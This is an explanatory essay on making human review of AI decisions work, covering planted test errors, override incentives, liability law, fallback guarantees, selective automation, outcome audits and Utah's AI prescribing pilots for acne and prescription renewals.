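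Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make planted errors convincing. An employer can alter correct outputs, which is easy to do in large numbers, but the resulting errors may look artificial. It can also reuse real mistakes that the AI made and someone corrected. These look natural, but they include only mistakes that people noticed, so they can't test for errors that reviewers habitually miss. A reviewer might also recognise an old case, or notice that the AI no longer makes that kind of mistake.

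Yin and colleagues do not discuss what happens if a planted error takes effect. When an airport screener misses an artificial gun, there is no real gun in the bag, but if a radiologist signs a planted all-clear for a patient with a bleed, the software has to stop the report before it reaches the ward. In the example with 1,000 outputs, the reviewer misses 25 planted errors and catches about 0.5 real errors on average. If more than about 2% of the missed planted errors reached patients, the check would cause more errors than it prevented.

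Planting errors to test reviewers is suitable for work that waits for approval, because software can hold back a planted error after the reviewer has signed. If a process continues unless someone intervenes, as when an agent sends messages, the test is suitable only in a copy of the system. A hospital can reduce the risk of a planted error affecting a patient's care by using scans of former patients whose diagnosis it already knows.

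Even without a bonus, planted errors would give a deployer a direct estimate of *d*, the chance that a reviewer notices an error. Of the three hypothetical offices with the same 0.9% override rate, planted errors would quickly expose the one with inattentive reviewers. They might not distinguish it from the office where reviewers notice errors but keep quiet, which would have equally poor results if its reviewers let planted errors stand too.

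### Making it safer to object

An employer can promise not to penalize reviewers for reasonable overrides. In the threshold rule *(B + k)/(A + B)*, removing the penalty of 6 per override from the earlier example lowers the threshold for objecting from 67% to 17%. If the employer also excused every mistaken override, the threshold would fall to zero and the reviewer might overturn outputs on the slightest doubt. It therefore makes sense to exclude careless overrides from the promise.

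The nearest evidence, from Kentucky's bail law, suggests that official backing can change decisions, but the law protected judges who followed a recommendation, not those who rejected one. Employees may also doubt an employer's promise to protect them when they override an algorithm. If naviHealth had protected overrides but kept its length-of-stay target, case managers would still have had a reason to follow the algorithm.

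Some employers have instead made overrides harder. Among the practices that Green thinks researchers should evaluate is one from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where overriding the child-welfare algorithm requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval. This may prevent careless overrides, but it raises *k*, the effort of objecting. An employer could restore the balance by also asking for written reasons when reviewers accept an output. If accepting takes effort *j*, the threshold becomes

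**(B + k − j)/(A + B)**

With *A* = *B* = 1 and *k* = 0.5, it is 0.75 if accepting takes no effort and 0.5 if accepting takes as much effort as overriding. Explaining every decision would be expensive, so an employer might ask for reasons in a random sample of accepted cases, without telling reviewers in advance which ones.

A minimum review time would rule out reviews as short as the 1.2-second average that ProPublica reported for Cigna's doctors, and a regulator could enforce it from computer logs. If a reviewer handles 200 claims a day at 30 seconds each, a two-minute minimum would raise the daily reviewing time from 100 minutes to 400. The main objection is that a reviewer can open a file and wait without reading it. The rule is more useful as a limit on workload, because an employer could no longer assign 500 reviews a day, which would take at least 1,000 minutes, to someone who works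 480 minutes.

### Moving liability from the reviewer to the organisation

Legislators can change who pays when supervision fails. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin starts from a test US courts use for negligence, under which someone is at fault for omitting a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. Htin argues that this test fails if the reviewer can't take the precaution. For example, if a hospital buys an AI tool because it finds tumours too faint for people to see, a radiologist can't confirm its findings by looking harder.

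Htin would therefore place the main duties on organisations. Deployers would have to design the reviewer's job around what people can do and train reviewers for the AI's failures as well as its normal operation. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume its developer negligent unless the developer showed that it had followed a recognised standard, such as the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Deployers and developers would both have to monitor the system after release and report failures.

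Htin prefers this to strict liability, under which a developer would pay for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. The concern is that strict liability would discourage innovation and open-source development, and would be poorly suited to systems that change after sale. But under Htin's approach, a developer could document every step of a recognised standard and still sell a tool that nobody can supervise, much as a reviewer can sign off on an output without checking it. Strict liability would avoid this problem because the developer would be liable for harm regardless of what it had documented.

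Moving liability from radiologists to their hospital can also make them less willing to override the AI, because an override takes effort and they have little to lose from a mistake. The arrangement is fairer to radiologists, but errors may increase unless the hospital acts on its new incentive to improve supervision, for example by giving radiologists more time or making overrides easier.

The EU has moved some liability to providers. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI, placed on the market after that date. Bauer explains that it introduces duties to disclose evidence and rebuttable presumptions of a defect and of causation, including where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. In such cases, an injured person must still show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The directive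 covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss such as a wrongly refused benefit.

The directive mainly targets manufacturers, so it does little about a hospital that gives its radiologists too many scans. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including those against deployers. The European Commission withdrew it from its work programme in February 2025 and has not proposed a successor. National law therefore still decides whether a patient can sue the hospital for poor supervision.

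### Contracts that promise a human fallback

A client could also demand a financial guarantee that people can take over if the AI fails. Bauer uses a model to examine why this might not work. A consulting firm that produces reports with AI might say its experts can redo them, but the client can't tell whether that is true. The firm can make the claim believable by promising to pay a large sum if the work fails, because a firm without real experts would have to pay more often.

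Let *v* be the value of the contract and *θ* the chance that the client can prove a failure that has occurred. To compensate the client on average, the promised sum has to be at least

**v/θ**

If the contract is worth €100,000 and the client can prove half of all failures, the sum must be €200,000. The promise works only if the firm could pay that much and a court would enforce it. If the firm checks its work with the same AI model that produced it, *θ* is lower and the necessary sum is larger.

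A court that enforces only compensation for the actual loss would reduce the €200,000 to €100,000, and the promise would no longer distinguish good firms from bad ones. Since a 2015 Supreme Court decision, English courts can enforce a sum larger than the loss unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Keeping a human fallback might count as such an interest. Bauer argues that a court would recognise this interest only if clients were paying for fallbacks, and clients will pay for them only if they expect courts to enforce the promises.

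This circle has two stable outcomes. In Bauer's calibration for England, if people expect courts to enforce more than 1.77 times the actual loss, expectations rise towards four times the loss and the guarantees work. Below 1.77, expectations fall to simple compensation and the guarantees fail. Insurers began to exclude generative AI from some policies in January 2026. If these exclusions keep the sums firms can afford to promise below the threshold for long enough, then in the model, restoring the insurance later will not restore the guarantees.

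Bauer knows of no court that has recognised a fallback as a legitimate interest, and the 1.77 is a calibration, not an estimate from observed contracts. A computer has checked part of the mathematics, but that does not test the legal premise. Firms could also avoid the problem by writing the guarantee as a price reduction, which English courts do not review as a penalty. The loss therefore can't exceed the cost of drafting such contracts. Bauer has a commercial interest in the subject, as founder and manager of a compliance advisory firm who has also published a practitioner book based on this work.

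The model also assumes that a client can learn about the fallback only through the guarantee. Watching the firm do the work without AI, where that is possible, gives a client better evidence than a promise to pay does.

### Testing the fallback

An organisation can test its fallback by switching the AI off for a day. At the benefits office in the earlier example, 200 claims arrive each working day, and the staff can decide 220 with AI or 80 without. A one-day test leaves a backlog of 120 claims, which takes six more working days to clear at 20 extra claims a day. Some claimants wait longer as a result, but the office learns how many claims its staff can still decide, which it needs to know to judge whether to suspend a faulty system. If even a one-day test would be too disruptive, the office already knows that it has no workable fallback for a longer failure.

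Regular practice without AI could preserve the skills people need to work when it is unavailable, but it reduces the AI's benefit. If AI saves 44% of the work of reading mammograms, as it did in the MASAI trial, reading a tenth of them without it reduces the saving to about 40%. Reading without AI may also harm patients, because the trial's results imply that radiologists would find about 1.4 fewer cancers per 1,000 women screened. Radiologists could instead practise on old scans, or read some current scans unaided and then again with AI, which protects patients but takes longer.

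How much practice people need is unclear, because there is only weak evidence that AI damages experienced professionals' skills. The form of the practice probably matters. At the accounting firm that lost its software, internal training sessions did not keep staff competent, and staff regained the skill by doing the calculations themselves. Htin also proposes that reviewers rehearse for AI failures, and compares this to US railway rules that require training on the limits of automated train control. Green warns that training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it.

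A cap on volume keeps time available for objections. Suppose a reviewer has *T* minutes, needs *t* minutes to accept an output and *s* extra minutes to override one, and the AI is wrong in a share *p* of cases. The reviewer can correct every error only if the number of cases is no more than

**T/(t + ps)**

If a reviewer has 480 minutes, takes 5 minutes to accept an output and 15 more to override one, and the AI's error rate is 10%, the cap is about 73 cases. Without overrides, the reviewer could process 96, so the employer needs roughly a third more reviewers under the cap. If it doesn't hire them, cases will queue, and managers may be tempted to let the remaining ones through unchecked. The cap also has to fall when the AI gets worse, and the employer may not notice that it has.

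EU financial law already requires some firms to plan how they would leave a technology supplier. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. A firm that buys a technology service to support a critical or important function must have an exit strategy. It has to identify alternatives, plan how to move its data and the service, and test the plan sufficiently. It must be able to leave without disrupting its business or harming its service to clients.

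DORA may require a bank that buys fraud scores from an AI company to have an exit plan, but Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act place no equivalent duty on a hospital that buys an AI tool. Extending exit plans to other sectors would raise *a*, the chance that a workable alternative exists, more directly than any rule about reviewers. But DORA addresses dependence on a supplier rather than on AI. The bank can comply by switching to another company's AI, which may make many of the same mistakes, and no one at the bank has to know how to assess a payment.

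### Deciding whether to use the system at all

Green proposes "institutional oversight," in which governments would settle most of these questions before they adopt an algorithm. An agency would first have to justify the system in writing. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be prohibited however accurate the system was. For other uses, the agency would consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, based on transparent tests of its accuracy and fairness.

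Green would rely mainly on the algorithm when the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, and warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. When the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, Green would have people decide alone. In mixed cases, people would also decide alone unless tests show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

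The agency would have to run those tests before it adopted the system. Green suggests starting with members of the public, because online experiments with them are quick and cheap, and then testing the staff who would use the system. The agency would also need a plan to monitor how staff use it, since their behaviour can change over time. A public body would then approve or reject the proposal. Green models this step on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

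Testing human supervision before adopting a system would have exposed some failures early. If Poland's employment service had tested its advisers under their normal workload, it might have discovered that they seldom overrode the algorithm. But testing delays adoption and costs money, and a small agency may have neither the staff nor the budget for it. A council can also approve a bad system. More fundamentally, a test before adoption measures reviewers who are new to the system and know that someone is watching. It can't show how carefully they will check after two years of good results, and an update can make the tested version obsolete within weeks.

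### Sending people only the uncertain cases

Selective automation lets the AI decide some cases alone and sends the rest to people. Agarwal and colleagues developed a way to choose which cases to send. Their AI gives each statement a probability *x* of being true, calibrated so that about 80% of statements rated 0.8 are true. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). Let *V(x)* be the share of statements that people judge correctly when they see the estimate *x*. People should decide only if

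**V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)**

When the AI was completely unsure (*x* = 0.5), people were right 62% of the time and the AI would have been right half the time. People did better than the AI when its estimate was between 0.33 and 0.69, and worse outside that range. With this method, a deployer can measure *V* once and use it to predict the results of many arrangements, without a new experiment for each.

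Agarwal and colleagues checked the predictions with 2,000 new participants. Every prediction was within about 2 percentage points of the measured result.

| Arrangement | Correct answers | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide every case without the AI's estimate | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide every case with the estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with the estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
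| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without the estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

Selective automation was more accurate than having people decide everything, and took less than half the time. Showing people the AI's estimate in the uncertain cases made almost no difference. An organisation that wants independent judgements can therefore hide the estimate, which loses little accuracy and prevents people from deferring to it.

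People contribute less when the AI is better. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that GPT-5.6 Sol with web search would be right 86.4% of the time alone. If people saw its estimates and decided every case, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best division of work would send people 13.9% of cases, compared with 45.5% for the older model, and would improve on the AI alone by less than half a percentage point. These predictions assume that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to the old one's. The participants were also amateurs, and specialists might do better.

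The main objection is that nobody checks the cases the AI is confident about. If a faulty update made GPT-5.6 Sol wrong more often but no less confident, 86% of its outputs would still go without human review. The method also counts all errors equally, so an organisation that cares more about missed bleeds than false alarms would have to change the rule. The law also limits its use. In California, for example, an insurer could not let AI deny care as medically unnecessary, however confident the AI was.

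### Checking results after the fact

Outcome audits can cover cases that no reviewer sees. In these audits, independent professionals re-examine a random sample of decisions, or the organisation checks what happened to the people affected. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight because it aims to correct the system rather than individual outputs.

Audits are good at detecting large failures. If an AI system starts to get 10% of cases wrong, a random sample of 50 will contain at least one error 99.5% of the time. Showing that errors are very rare takes far more work. As a rule of thumb, if auditors find no errors in *n* cases, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about *3/n*. To show that it is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 cases without an error. At 20 minutes a case, that is 1,000 hours of professional time.

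An audit also comes too late for the people already affected, and no one can observe some outcomes, such as what a detained defendant would have done if released. Audits are therefore most suitable where individual errors do little harm, an expert can recognise them later and someone can correct them.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing a gradual move from approving every case to auditing a sample. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the AI can choose among eight creams and gels. A physician approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out and reviews those for the next 400 afterwards. After that, a physician reviews only a sample.

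Reports differ on how often these later reviews happen. HealthDay describes weekly reviews for the 400 patients and then a monthly check of at least 10% of prescriptions. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes daily reviews followed by weekly samples. With monthly checks, a faulty update could affect patients for up to a month before the next check, compared with up to a week with weekly samples.

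The pilot starts with a treatment for which less supervision seems reasonable. The likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and the rules exclude patients who have severe acne, are pregnant or have weakened immune systems. The app costs about $5 a month, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical dermatologist visit. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, objects that AI should not practise medicine by itself. He says any system that does so must meet the same high standards as people, and he doubts that it can.

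The first stage is too small to establish safety on its own. If physicians find no serious errors in 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and if they find none in 500, it could be as high as 0.6%. Nolla's chief medical adviser said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which may be stronger evidence, depending on how it judged the results. The later samples are likely to detect only common problems. If the AI treats 300 patients a month and a physician checks 30 of them, the sample has a 26% chance of including a wrong prescription when 1% are wrong, and a 96% chance when 10% are wrong.

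Nolla must report harmful side effects to the state within 24 hours, and must also report how often its AI agrees with the reviewing physicians, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. The side-effect reports are useful because they don't depend on a reviewer. The agreement rate could mislead the state, since physicians who see the AI's choice before making their own may just approve it. High agreement would then look like evidence of safety and seem to justify less supervision. The rate would be more informative if physicians chose a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's choice.

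The same problem affects an earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then sample about 10%. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), arguing that the programme was already safe because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. It invited the board to examine how often the AI and the physicians agreed.

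Green warns against this reasoning, which treats the presence of a reviewer as an answer to doubts about the system. The state did remove two drugs from Doctronic's list after the protest, and Nolla met the licensing board before its pilot began. A physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions, which makes the reviews more independent of the company.

Utah could easily end the acne pilot while it covers a few hundred patients, who can still see a doctor. Nolla estimates, according to KDXU, that about 100,000 people in Utah have acne at any time, that only 10% ever see a dermatologist, and that the average wait for an appointment is 61 days. If the app treated most of the others, Utah's dermatologists could not treat them all, and the state would find it much harder to stop the AI from prescribing.
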